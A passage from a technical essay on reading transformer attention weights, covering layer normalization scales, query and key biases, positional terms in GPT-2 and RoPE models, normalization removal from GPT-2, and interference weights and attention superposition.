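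Brody and colleagues expect this to matter less in larger models, where a vector is less likely to lie among the others. Their argument also assumes that queries can point in any direction. A GPT-2 head projects keys from 768 dimensions down to 64 before comparing them, and vectors on a sphere no longer all have the same length after this projection. A key could therefore be unselectable for one head even with normalization.

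### What query and key biases add

With the folded biases b_Q and b_K included, the score becomes

x_i^T W_QK x_j / (σ_i σ_j) + b_Q^T W_K x_j / σ_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K / σ_i + b_Q^T b_K

The last two terms are the same for every key, so the softmax cancels them. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, derived this for attention without normalization and concluded that one can always remove the key bias. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved the same and checked it on language tasks.

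The second term does matter because it depends only on the key, so it gives some tokens more attention whatever the query is. The full QK circuit W_E^T W_QK W_E omits this term, so a complete reading also needs the row b_Q^T W_K W_E, which has one number per token. A model without a query bias can still have this term, because folding in the layer normalization offset β creates a query bias of W_Q β.

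*Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) adds a learned score of this kind directly to each key. The softmax exponentiates the score, which multiplies the key's weight by the same positive factor for every query. During training, these learned scores came to approximate each key's average ordinary score over all queries, more closely in deeper layers. The query-bias term in GPT-2 scales each key's weight in the same way, though its size need not follow that pattern.

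A query bias also limits the comparison with temperature. The query's scale divides the first term but not the second, so with a bias, even the query's scale can change the order of the keys. If keys A and B again have scores of 2 and 2.5, and the bias adds 0.4 to A, then B leads by 2.5 to 2.4 at a query scale of 1. At a query scale of 2, A leads by 1.4 to 1.25.

Value biases are simpler because the attention weights sum to one, so a value bias adds the same vector, W_O b_V, wherever the head attends. TransformerLens moves these vectors into a single output bias for the whole layer. Value biases can still matter to the model, and Namazifar and colleagues argue that they have a more prominent role than query biases, but they give no information about what a head copies.

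### How scales change copying

Apart from the constant bias, a head's output is

h_i = Σ_j (A_ij / σ_j) W_OV x_j

The source token's scale, σ_j, changes the strength of what the head writes but not its direction. For a single source token, the order of the promoted outputs stays the same, so top-k copy tests and the relation scores in MAPS don't depend on σ_j. Comparisons between source tokens do depend on it, because each token's coefficient is its attention divided by its scale. A token with 60% of the attention and a scale of 3 has a coefficient of 0.2, half that of a token with 40% and a scale of 1.

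The eigenvalue copying score can change when source tokens have different layer normalization scales, because each scale divides a different column of the circuit. Dividing the whole circuit by one σ leaves the score unchanged. The circuit with columns (−1, −2) and (3, 4) had a perfect score of 1. If the source scales are 1 and 4, the columns become (−1, −2) and (0.75, 1), the eigenvalues are about ±0.71i, and the score is 0. This example is extreme, and a symmetric circuit with only positive nonzero eigenvalues keeps its score of 1 for any set of scales.

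The final normalization causes a different problem because it divides the whole residual stream by a single scale, which makes one head's effect on the logits depend on what all the other components wrote. Suppose, for simplicity, that this normalization divides the final vector by its length. One head writes (3, 0), the other components together write (0, 4), and the logits of tokens A and B are the first and second coordinates of the normalized vector.

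| | Final vector | Length | Logit of A | Logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the head | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Without the head | (0, 4) | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The head lowers B's logit by 0.2, although it wrote nothing in B's direction. No entry of its OV circuit contains this effect.

The final layer normalization can also hide a head's importance in ablations. Removing a head often shrinks the final vector, so the normalization scales up the remaining contributions. If those also favour the correct token, the token regains part of its lost logit even though no other component has changed its output. A comment on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* connects the final normalization to self-repair in this way.

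### Why paths through different layers are hard to compare

A path from a token to the logits picks up one division each time a component reads from the stream. For a virtual head made of h1 and h2 that carries information from position m through j to i, the contribution is

A^h2_ij A^h1_jm W_U W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 x_m / (σ_final,i σ_2,j σ_1,m)

where σ_1 and σ_2 are the scales at the two heads' layers. Elhage and colleagues describe the scales as a variable reweighting of the paths. Two paths that read the same positions at the same layers share their scales, so we can compare their weights. Paths through different layers don't.

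Suppose two paths have strengths of 6 and 12 in the weights, but layer normalization divides the first path's input by 1 and the second's by 4. Ignoring the final scale, which both paths share, they contribute 6 and 3, so the second contributes half as much despite having twice the strength in the weights. A high composition score between two late heads is therefore not directly comparable with the same score between two early heads.

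### When the scale itself does the work

σ complicates weight readings, but a network can also use it to compute. *Re-Examining LayerNorm* describes a small network that learned to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral, with layer normalization as its only nonlinear step.

Language models seem to use the scale to regulate their confidence. "Confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer have large output weights but affect all logits about equally, so their direct effect nearly cancels in the softmax. But such a neuron can enlarge the final vector, which increases the scale, shrinks the differences between logits and makes the prediction less certain.

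Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium by replacing their activations with averages. This increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in a version without normalization. An attention head could in principle work the same way, and a vocabulary projection would then show almost nothing.

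### Removing normalization from GPT-2

Heimersheim removed the input-dependent scale from GPT-2 small by replacing σ with a constant, its average over 16 prompts. Doing this everywhere at once broke the model beyond repair, so he fine-tuned it on its usual kind of web text while disabling the normalization layers one at a time:

1. Fine-tune for about 200 steps with every layer intact.
2. Fix the scale before each MLP, layer by layer.
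3. Fix the scale for queries and keys, then separately for values.
4. Fix the final scale before the unembedding.
5. Remove the separate constants that had handled the first position and end-of-text tokens.

The whole process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one A100 GPU. The best model had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, compared with 2.966 for a GPT-2 fine-tuned in the same way with normalization. It scored 29.5% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, compared with 30.0% for the model with normalization. Heimersheim roughly estimated that a loss difference of 0.05 corresponds to having 93 million parameters instead of 117 million.

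Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a training penalty for differences in σ between positions, because an earlier procedure without it did not scale to the larger models. Longer fine-tuning did not close the remaining gap in loss.

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, instead removed all the chosen normalization layers together. Each layer's output was a mixture of the normalized vector and one with a fixed scale, and a single setting gradually shifted every layer from the first to the second. They also tried keeping the final normalization. Without it, a model can reduce its loss by making all its logits larger once the right answer has the highest logit, so they needed a penalty to hold the scale in place.

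| Loss on OpenWebText | Fine-tuned with normalization | All removed (Baroni and colleagues) | All removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) | All but the final one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.0126 | 3.0797 | 3.0685 | 3.0584 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.7390 | 2.7642 | 2.7715 | 2.7550 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.6240 | 2.6384 | 2.6230 | 2.6277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.4799 | 2.5052 | 2.5305 | 2.5144 |

On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, Baroni and colleagues' XL model without normalization had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. Failures on a few sequences caused the high average, and the median losses were close (1.09 and 1.01). The models without normalization were also overconfident.

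These experiments give some indirect evidence about weight readings. Heimersheim found the value path more sensitive to a fixed scale than the query and key path. In some of Baroni and colleagues' runs, the query and key normalization could be removed from all layers at once, while the value normalization always had to be removed gradually. These results are a little surprising, because a key's scale can change which tokens get the most attention, while a value's scale changes only how strongly a token contributes. The results suggest that reordering is rarely a serious problem in GPT-2, although fine-tuning may have repaired any damage.

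Heimersheim takes the small loss in performance as evidence that treating the scale as constant probably doesn't hide important behaviour. But the original model fails completely when every scale is made constant. Researchers who freeze scales usually keep the values recorded on the prompt they are studying, which is a much milder assumption than the single constant used in a weight reading. Still, a reading of one head assumes a constant scale only once or twice, so its errors are less likely to compound than in the whole model.

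### Which readings became more accurate

Direct logit attribution multiplies a head's actual output by W_U and divides by the final scale recorded in that run. In the two-token example, it gives the head 0.6 for A and 0 for B, but omits the −0.2. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, Baroni and colleagues compared this attribution with the head's true direct effect, which they measured by subtracting the head's output and recomputing the final scale.

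| GPT-2 small | Average error, as a share of the average direct effect |
|---|---|
| Original | 49% |
| Fine-tuned with normalization | 58% |
| Without normalization | 0% |

The zero is expected because the two calculations are algebraically the same when the scale is fixed. The 49% is more informative, but it measures the error of direct logit attribution, which starts from the head's real output. An OV reading can also be wrong about the head's input or attention. The comparison used only the correct token's logit, so unless the unembedding was centred first, the error includes shifts common to all logits, which don't affect predictions.

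Attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching quickly, was about as inaccurate without normalization as with it on 480 IOI prompts. Many researchers had blamed normalization for its errors, but most of the error presumably comes from other nonlinear steps, such as the softmax and the MLPs.

In a model without normalization, the formulas for QK and OV readings contain no unknown scale, so raw scores rank the keys correctly for any given residual vectors. What those vectors contain is still uncertain. No published study appears to have compared QK or OV readings of the same heads before and after removing normalization, for example by recomputing their copying, matching or composition scores.

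Such a comparison would have to separate the effect of cleaner readings from the effect of changed heads, because fine-tuning altered the models. The first token's residual vector grows to a length of about 3,600 in the original GPT-2 Medium but stays between about 300 and 500 in the version without layer normalization. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%. Baroni and colleagues say the models' internals are similar but advise caution in using the new models as stand-ins for the originals.

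They also released versions fine-tuned for the same number of steps with normalization intact, which would serve as suitable controls. One could compute each head's scores in both versions, then use patching to test whether the scores predict the head's effects better in the model without normalization.

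## 2025 to 2026: Separating position from content in the QK matrix

The full QK circuit W_E^T W_QK W_E leaves out position, so it would show almost nothing of what a previous-token head does. In the first layer of GPT-2, we can recover the positional part exactly, because the residual stream there contains only a token embedding and a position vector.

### Four terms in one score

Let e_i be the embedding of the token at position i, and p_i the learned vector for that position. GPT-2 adds the two, so without normalization and biases the attention score is

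(e_i + p_i)^T W_QK (e_j + p_j) = e_i^T W_QK e_j + e_i^T W_QK p_j + p_i^T W_QK e_j + p_i^T W_QK p_j

| Term | Name | What a head dominated by it would do |
|---|---|---|
| e_i^T W_QK e_j | Content-content | Attend to tokens that fit the current one, wherever they are |
| e_i^T W_QK p_j | Content-position | Attend to a place that depends on the current token, such as the start of the text from every full stop |
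| p_i^T W_QK e_j | Position-content | Attend to certain kinds of token whatever the current token is, with preferences that change through the text |
| p_i^T W_QK p_j | Position-position | Attend by location alone, such as to the previous token |

The softmax exponentiates the sum, so the exponentials of the terms multiply in the attention weights. A head with large content-content and position-position terms favours tokens that both fit the current token and are in the right position. Some terms may be negligible. Removing the position-dependent part of the QK circuit barely changed accuracy in the maximum-finding models of Gross and colleagues.

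No single one of the four terms can make the attention distance depend on the current token, such as two tokens back for one word and three for another. The content-position term depends on the current token but not on its position, and the position-position term depends on both positions but not on the token. Models with relative position vectors can make distance depend on the token in one term. *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) gives a version of the score in which a vector for the distance i − j replaces p_j, and calls the corresponding term content-based relative positional addressing.

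### Finding the previous token by rotation

Sinusoidal position vectors, which the original transformer used, show how a QK matrix can select a distance. The vector p_n for position n contains a pair (cos ωn, sin ωn) for each of several frequencies ω. Each pair is a point on a circle that moves by ω radians per position. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) notes that the dot product of p_i and p_j is Σ cos(ω(i − j)), which depends only on the distance between the two positions. It is largest when i = j, so a head whose QK matrix is the identity would attend to its own position.

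To move the peak, let S be the matrix that rotates each pair by its own ω. *CAPE* (2021) uses the fact that such a matrix turns the vector for one position into the vector for the next, so S p_j = p_{j+1}. If W_QK = S, the position-position term is

p_i^T S p_j = p_i^T p_{j+1} = Σ cos(ω(i − j − 1))

and the highest score is at j = i − 1, the previous token.

With a single frequency of 1 radian per position, the previous token scores 1 and the tokens on either side of it score 0.54. Multiplying the scores by 5 would give the previous token ten times as much attention as either neighbour. But the cosine repeats, and the token 45 positions back scores 0.9998. We would have to multiply the scores by about 15,000 to give the previous token ten times as much attention as that one.

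A slow frequency has the opposite problem. At 0.1 radians per position the pattern takes 63 positions to repeat, but the neighbours score 0.995. Adding frequencies together solves both problems:

| Frequency | 1 back | 2 back | 7 back | 45 back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| Sum | 3.00 | 2.41 | 0.80 | −0.31 |

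These three frequencies almost line up again 64 positions back, where the sum is 2.98, so longer texts need slower frequencies as well. A 64-dimensional head has room for up to 32 frequencies, since each takes two dimensions.

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on how sharply a head with only one frequency can peak if it must be able to select any of n positions. In their construction, the highest score exceeds the second highest by at most 2π²/n², because n points on a circle can't all be more than 2π/n apart. This limit is 0.077 for 16 tokens and 0.002 for 100.

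### How GPT-2 rejoins split words

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of expansion to the first layer of GPT-2 small. GPT-2's tokenizer splits " sapiens" into " sap" and "iens", and many researchers think early layers put such pieces back together. To help, a head at "iens" has to attend to a token that is close by and fits with "iens".

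Kamoda and colleagues folded layer normalization into the weights and dropped the key bias, but they kept the division by σ. With the folded query bias b_Q, the score has six terms:

(e_i^T W_QK e_j + e_i^T W_QK p_j + p_i^T W_QK e_j + p_i^T W_QK p_j) / (σ_i σ_j) + b_Q^T W_K e_j / σ_j + b_Q^T W_K p_j / σ_j

The last two terms split the effect of the query bias into a part for tokens and a part for positions.

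In the first layer, σ can also be computed from the weights. Rare tokens have embeddings with larger variance (the rank correlation between variance and frequency is −0.63), so a table of raw products would exaggerate their scores. Dividing by σ corrects for this by making the token vectors almost equal in length.

The content-content term was often highest for tokens that complete the current token's word or phrase. With "iens" as the current token, the two highest-scoring tokens in head 7, out of 50,257, were " sap" and "Al" (as in "Aliens"). For "yo" the highest was "Tok", and for " Korea" it was " North".

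To compare heads, Kamoda and colleagues measured how well this term ranked the tokens that come just before each current token in web text. They used the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Head 7 averaged 0.88, head 11 0.81, and head 6 0.79. Head 1 averaged only 0.40. Its highest scores are for pairs of identical tokens, which don't help rejoin a word like " sapiens".

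The measure counts common predecessors more heavily, so a head that favoured common tokens in general might also score well. Ranking the tokens by overall frequency would have been a useful baseline. The examples for head 7 are too specific for a general preference for common tokens to explain all of the 0.88, but it could explain some of it.

The two purely positional terms explain the preference for close tokens. The query-bias term for positions rises almost linearly with j. Adding cj to the scores in row i has the same effect as subtracting c(i − j), because the two differ only by ci, which is constant across the row and doesn't change the softmax. GPT-2 has thus learned a nearly linear penalty for distance, similar to the one ALiBi builds into a model by hand. The position-position term is wavy, with high values near the current position. Applying the softmax to the sum of the two terms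 puts nearly all the weight on nearby tokens, and the waves almost disappear.

### Checking the positional reading against real attention

Kamoda and colleagues compared the attention predicted from the two positional terms with average attention on web text at position 500. The prediction matched well for head 7 but not for head 1. They attribute the mismatch to head 1's content-content term, which ranges from −47 to 127, while its position-position term stays roughly between −40 and 0. Even when the positional terms are analyzed correctly, they can therefore mispredict the attention of a head that relies on content.

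They also removed each of the six terms from the scores and measured how much the attention pattern changed. Removing the content-content term, the position-position term or either query-bias term changed it most. Removing either of the two mixed terms changed it less, so treating position and content as separate influences is a reasonable simplification for this layer. The query-bias term for tokens generally favours rare tokens. In head 7, its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68.

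This is good evidence about the components of attention in the first layer, but weaker evidence about rejoining words. Kamoda and colleagues do not report ablating head 7 to test whether later layers can still recognise " sapiens" without it. They also do not explain how the model avoids joining a single-token word to the word before it.

### One QK matrix for each distance

Models with RoPE don't add position vectors to the embeddings, so the four-term expansion doesn't apply to them directly. With τ = j − i, which is −1 for the previous token, the score is

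x_i^T (W_Q^T R_τ W_K) x_j

The head has a different QK matrix for every offset τ. The rotation R_τ acts separately on each pair of dimensions and turns pair k by g_k τ radians. That pair contributes

a_k cos(g_k τ + φ_k)

to the score, where a_k is the product of the lengths of the query and key within the pair, and φ_k is the angle from the query to the key before rotation. In the standard setup, g_k ranges from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000.

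RoPE does not by itself make attention fade with distance, though this is a common view. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the fading depends on special assumptions, such as queries and keys that are all the same constant vector. If queries and keys have random Gaussian entries, the expected score is zero at every distance. For any nonzero query and any distance, some key makes the score peak exactly at that distance. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that attention to close tokens may be obvious in RoPE models, since their positional parameters are fixed before training, but these results mean that a preference for close tokens has to be checked in the learned weights.

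### Fast rotations for position, slow rotations for content

A RoPE head can attend to the previous token if every token has the same key and every query is that key rotated back by one step. All the cosines then peak at τ = −1. Fast pairs make the peak sharp. One token away from it, the fastest cosine falls from 1 to 0.54, while the slowest falls by only five billionths. Slow pairs are useful for matching content because they are insensitive to small changes in position. At 1/10,000 radians per token, two vectors that start out aligned still have a cosine of 0.995 after 1,000 tokens.

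Barbero and colleagues looked for this division of labour in Gemma 7B by measuring the lengths of queries and keys at each frequency on ten Shakespeare quotations. Most of the length was in the slow pairs. In the first layer, heads 5 and 8 stood out for their use of fast pairs. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one. The team found that heavy use of the fastest pairs consistently indicated a positional head. They ran the model to get these measurements, but one could compute the first-layer measurements from the weights and embeddings alone.

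One head can use both fast and slow pairs. Another Gemma head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-text marker. Barbero and colleagues think it detects the apostrophe with fast pairs and finds the marker with a band of slow ones. Calling this head just "positional" or just "content-based" would leave out part of what it does.

To test the role of slow pairs, the team trained 2-billion-parameter models and switched off the rotation in the slowest quarter of the pairs. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly on one dataset, from 4.463 to 4.441, and stayed at about 6.44 on another. The models evidently did not need positional information from those pairs.

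### Defining positional and content-based heads

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) defined positional and symbolic behaviour exactly in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. Suppose we shuffle the vectors that a head can attend to. The head acts positionally if every position keeps its score, and symbolically, or by content, if each score moves with its vector. They proved that a head can do both on the same input only if all the scores are equal. A head that comes close to both must have nearly uniform attention.

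For real models, the definitions become two scores, computed by swapping blocks of the prompt and comparing the average attention to each block before and after the swap. The prompts listed 256 people and their favourite colours, then asked about one of them. In Gemma-2-2B, early layers were more positional and late layers more content-based. Slow frequencies followed content, and moderately fast ones followed position. At the fastest frequencies, some heads scored high on both measures, which indicates nearly uniform attention.

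This last result seems to conflict with Gemma 7B, where the fastest pairs drive the previous-token head. Averaging over blocks may explain part of the difference. A block such as "Alice likes the color Red;" has about six tokens, and a pair that turns by 1 radian per token completes a full turn in 6.3 tokens. Its peaks and troughs would nearly cancel within each block, so the attention would look uniform even if it varied sharply from token to token.

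Urrutia and colleagues also trained small models with one head and one frequency. Models with a suitably fast frequency learned to return the symbol at a requested position, and models with a slow one learned to find a matching symbol. Finding the most recent of several matches requires both content and position. One frequency was not enough for this task, but a non-rotating pair and a rotating pair could solve it together. These experiments are better evidence that frequency matters than the correlations in Gemma, because the researchers controlled each model's frequency.

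The 2026 paper studied longer chains of such steps in a 12-layer model with one head per layer. In one task, a number specified how many tokens to jump back, while in the other, a letter identified the earlier pair to jump to. The model needed both positional and content-based heads for the number task, but only content-based heads for the letter task. In a positional layer, the keys pointed in roughly the same direction and the queries spread out in different directions according to the number, as in the theoretical construction.

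The 2026 analysis also predicts that content matching will keep working in longer texts. With frequencies typical of the trained models and an alphabet of eight letters, the bound on the gap between the two highest scores at 100 tokens is 0.13 for the letter construction and 0.002 for the number construction. The trained letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length, while the number model barely worked beyond its training length. GPT 5.5 and two other commercial models were much better at a one-step letter task than at the number version. That result fits the theory but cannot confirm the mechanism, because the models' heads were not accessible.

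### Changing the matching score for RoPE

The eigenvalue copying score and other OV readings need no change for RoPE. A matching score does, because the full QK circuit now depends on the offset:

M_τ = W_E^T W_Q^T R_τ W_K W_E

The shortcut from 2021 still applies. M_τ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as R_τ (W_K W_E W_E^T W_Q^T). We can therefore compute the small matrix in parentheses once and multiply it by R_τ for each offset τ.

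For example, suppose a head has a single rotating pair with frequency g and the matrix in brackets is the identity. The eigenvalues at offset τ are cos(gτ) ± i sin(gτ), so the matching score is cos(gτ). If g is 1, the score is 1 at offset 0 but −0.99 three tokens back, where the head would give copies of the current token low attention scores. If g is 0.001, the score is 0.995 even at 100 tokens back. Without the rotation, the score is 1 for both frequencies, because W_Q^T W_K is the QK matrix for offset 0, where a token attends to itself. To match earlier copies of a token, a head needs a high score at the distances where those copies occur.

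The row means affect attention across offsets, although they have no effect within a single table. The mean of a row in M_τ is the average score between the current token and all possible tokens at that distance, so it measures a positional preference. It therefore makes sense to compute the matching score from the centred tables and to plot the row means separately against τ. A previous-token head should show a peak in the means at −1 and little structure in the centred tables. A duplicate-token head should show clear structure in the centred tables and no peak in the means at −1.

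To test an induction head, we can insert the previous-token head's OV matrix as before:

R_τ W_K^h2 W_O^h1 W_V^h1 W_E W_E^T (W_Q^h2)^T

The score should stay high over a wide range of offsets, since the earlier occurrence can be anywhere. Merullo and colleagues could not compute Q- and K-composition scores as single numbers for RoPE models, but these scores can likewise be computed at each offset and plotted as a curve. A weak curve for one head doesn't rule out a strong effect in the layer, because several heads may contribute to it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore analyses previous-token attention through interactions between smaller weight components, which typically span more than one head.

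### Why the split fails in later layers

After GPT-2's first attention layer, the residual vector at position j also contains

Σ_m A_jm W_OV (e_m + p_m) / σ_m

from each head. With twelve heads, that adds twelve parts that come from tokens and twelve that come from positions. Together with the original embedding and position vector, this makes 26 parts, so even without the MLP the second layer's score would have 26², or 676, terms. Their sizes depend on the first layer's attention patterns, which the weights alone don't determine. The MLP's nonlinear output has no separate token and position parts at all.

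The names of the terms also become misleading once earlier heads have written positional information into the residual vectors. An induction head compares the current token with a token identity that a previous-token head wrote at position j. This comparison looks like a content-content term even though it selects a position by the token just before it. Similarly, the signal from the inhibition heads to the name movers in the IOI circuit carries a position in the prompt.

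RoPE models start with no positional information in the residual stream, but their heads can add it. For example, a head that attends equally to every token up to position i gives the start-of-text marker a weight of 1/i. The marker's contribution to the head's output shrinks as i grows, so later layers could use its size as a rough measure of position.

Late layers in Gemma-2-2B are mostly content-based under the 2025 definitions, but those definitions treat the whole residual vector as content. An induction head therefore counts as content-based even though its keys contain information about the preceding token. Swapping whole sentences doesn't separate a token's own content from this information either, because most tokens move together with their predecessors. The result shows that late heads attend to the same vectors when they move within the prompt, but those vectors may already contain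 information about order.

### Attention to the first token

Many heads, like the apostrophe head, attend to the first token by default. If every text begins with the same marker, attention patterns cannot show whether such a head responds to the marker's content or its position. Averaged over a text, the attention looks like a strong preference for the first position in either case.

In GPT-2's first layer, Kamoda and colleagues traced some of this attention to the large σ at the first position, which comes from the exceptionally large variance of its position vector. Dividing a negative score by a larger σ brings it closer to zero, which raises it relative to other negative scores. For example, if a key at the first position and one at a later position both have a score of −20 before division by σ_j, and σ_j is 5 for the first and 1 for the later one, the scores become −4 and −20. After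 the usual division by 8, the first position gets e² (about 7.4) times as much attention as the later one.

This effect varies in strength with the length of the text. The learned distance penalty gives later positions ever higher scores, which can eventually exceed the first position's score. With the same weights, a head might then look like a first-token head near the start of a text and a recent-token head at position 500.

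As with the 2021 induction heads, attention to the first token often adds little to the output. Kamoda and colleagues cite a measurement in GPT-2 Medium, where the value vectors of other tokens were on average 19.4 times as long as the one at the start marker. Leaving out the first token and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 is therefore useful for a positional reading. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token and 15% to the previous one, the previous token receives 75% of the rest. The analysis has to report the 80% as well, because it determines how strongly the head copies anything.

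## 2023 to 2026: Superposition and units other than heads

By the middle layers, a head reads features as well as the token's own embedding. Features are directions in the residual stream that represent properties of the text, such as being in French or following the word "Aunt". Researchers would therefore like to read the weights between features instead of between tokens, but many of these weights exist only because superposition makes the features' directions overlap. A model can also spread one behaviour over several heads, in which case a correct reading of one head is incomplete.

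### Large weights that mean nothing

Suppose earlier components write 10,000 features and later components read 10,000 others, with every direction chosen at random in 768 dimensions. The cosine between two such directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of √(1/768), or 0.036. But among the 100 million pairs, the largest cosine will be roughly 0.2, and about 3,000 pairs will have a cosine of at least 0.15 in absolute value. If training had produced one real connection of that size, its cosine would not distinguish it from these chance pairs.

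Chance overlaps are larger inside a head because the head compares queries and keys in far fewer dimensions. If its matrices sent the same features to random directions in 64 dimensions, the largest cosine would be about 0.63.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. They studied them in small networks that squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then try to recover it:

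x' = ReLU(W^T W x + b)

Here W compresses the features, W^T reads them back, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Ideally, the virtual weights W^T W would be the identity matrix. When three features are 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, each has a weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the other two.

Let b be zero. If only the first feature is active, W^T W x is (1, −0.5, −0.5), and the ReLU turns this into the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). If the first two features are active together, W^T W x is (0.5, 0.5, −1) and the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so both come out at half their size. The weight of −0.5 causes an error only when the two features are active together.

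The same applies to attention scores. A query feature with activation a and a key feature with activation b add a × b × (their virtual weight) to the score, so they add nothing unless both are active. A head might have a large weight between a query feature for Hebrew and a key feature for Java code. On text where the two never appear together, the weight doesn't affect any score, and removing it would not lower the training loss. In a Java file with Hebrew comments, it could change where the head attends. The matrices are identical in both cases, so the weights alone cannot show whether the connection matters.

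The largest weights may even be between features that are never active together. Olah and colleagues trained a network on two sets of 100 features, with only one set active at a time. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within a set, and some were very large and negative. Sorting the weights by size would have turned up many pairs of features that never interact.

Olah and colleagues identified the real weights in two ways. They removed each weight and measured the change in loss, and they trained a second network from a different random start. The real weights were similar in both networks, while the interference weights were independent. Both methods require a lot of compute in a large model, where the number of weights to check grows with the square of the number of features.

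A size threshold takes little compute but is unreliable. In a network that stored 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues describe all these results as very preliminary.

### Interference in a trained language model

The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* moves from toy networks to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, the same model that completes "ACETYLCHOLINE". It has no layer normalization, so its virtual weights contain no unknown scale. The researchers trained a transcoder to replace the MLP with a network whose hidden units are rarely active features. Multiplying out all the weights between tokens, positions, features and logits gave about 331 million virtual weights.

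Effectiveness is how much removing one of these weights would change the model's output probabilities, estimated over about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness is how much removing the weight raises the loss, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Helpfulness takes a lot of compute to calculate, so it was measured only for selected weights and random samples.

The largest weight from "IN" to any output was the one to "utions", and it was interference. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN". The weight was roughly a thousand times less effective than the token's most effective weights, and the little effect it had was harmful.

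Large weights are sometimes informative. The largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text promoted pieces of Chinese characters and were very helpful, but those for a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages promoted Arabic script. Weights in the QK tables were generally less effective than those that act directly on the logits, but they were also a mix of helpful and misleading.

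Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead did much more harm. So most of the virtual weights are dispensable, but the model is still not readable, because the 70% cut leaves about 99 million weights, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. The team suspects that choosing better features would help more than improving how weights are filtered.

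One feature in this model also shows why paths can't always be interpreted separately. It responds to line breaks, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, so the direct weights alone make it appear to depend on position. The attention heads carry almost exactly the opposite positional signal, so the sum of the two is nearly constant.

### One behaviour in several heads

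Heads can combine in a similar way. As before, a single head that learns "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" also promotes "keep ... in bay". Two heads can avoid this error. Head A always attends to the current token and promotes "mind" at "in" and "bay" at "at". Head B has the same OV table with the sign reversed, but it attends to "keep" whenever that word appears earlier, and its OV column for "keep" is empty.

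| Text so far | Head A attends to | A adds to "mind" | Head B attends to | B adds to "mind" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in" after an earlier "keep" | "in" | 3 | "keep" | 0 | 3 |
| "in" with no "keep" | "in" | 3 | "in" | −3 | 0 |

An earlier "keep" now raises the logit of "mind" by 3, although "keep" has an empty OV column in both heads. Someone who read each head alone would conclude that head A always predicts "mind" after "in" and that head B suppresses this prediction. Both descriptions are correct, but neither includes the phrase "keep ... in mind". The same two heads could also learn "keep ... under wraps" and any number of similar phrases.

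Anthropic researchers trained a toy model on a task of this kind in 2023 and called the result attention head superposition. They first thought the task required more heads than the model had, then found that two heads could solve it exactly in this way. Whether such cases count as superposition is disputed, since each head has a clear function. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reserves the term for layers that perform more computations than there are heads involved. By that definition, the example qualifies if each phrase counts as a computation, but not if the whole family counts as a single computation.

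Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report in *Progress on Attention* that Anthropic's interpretability team made attention superposition a priority, partly because of a toy model.

One response is to replace the attention layer with one that has many more, narrower heads, only a few of which are active at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, these replacement layers contained finer-grained versions of induction and successor heads, and a family of heads for arithmetic. Other methods keep the original layer and look for better directions for describing its weights.

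### Dictionaries for queries and keys

Researchers often find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training separate autoencoders on queries and keys doesn't show which query features interact with which key features. The autoencoders also learn to reconstruct differences that the softmax removes. For example, if a token's score is already far below the others, lowering it further hardly changes the attention.

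Bilinear dictionary learning, developed in 2024, addresses both. Researchers trained two dictionaries together, one for queries and one for keys, mainly to reproduce the attention pattern rather than the query and key vectors. They used 2,400 features per dictionary in layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small. Multiplying the two dictionaries gives a virtual weight for each pair of query and key features in every head, or about 69 million weights per layer.

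They then trained a mask to remove as many of these weights as possible while keeping the attention pattern accurate. The mask removed over 99.9% of the weights and left between 25,000 and 51,000. It filters out interference, but both the dictionaries and the mask require text data.

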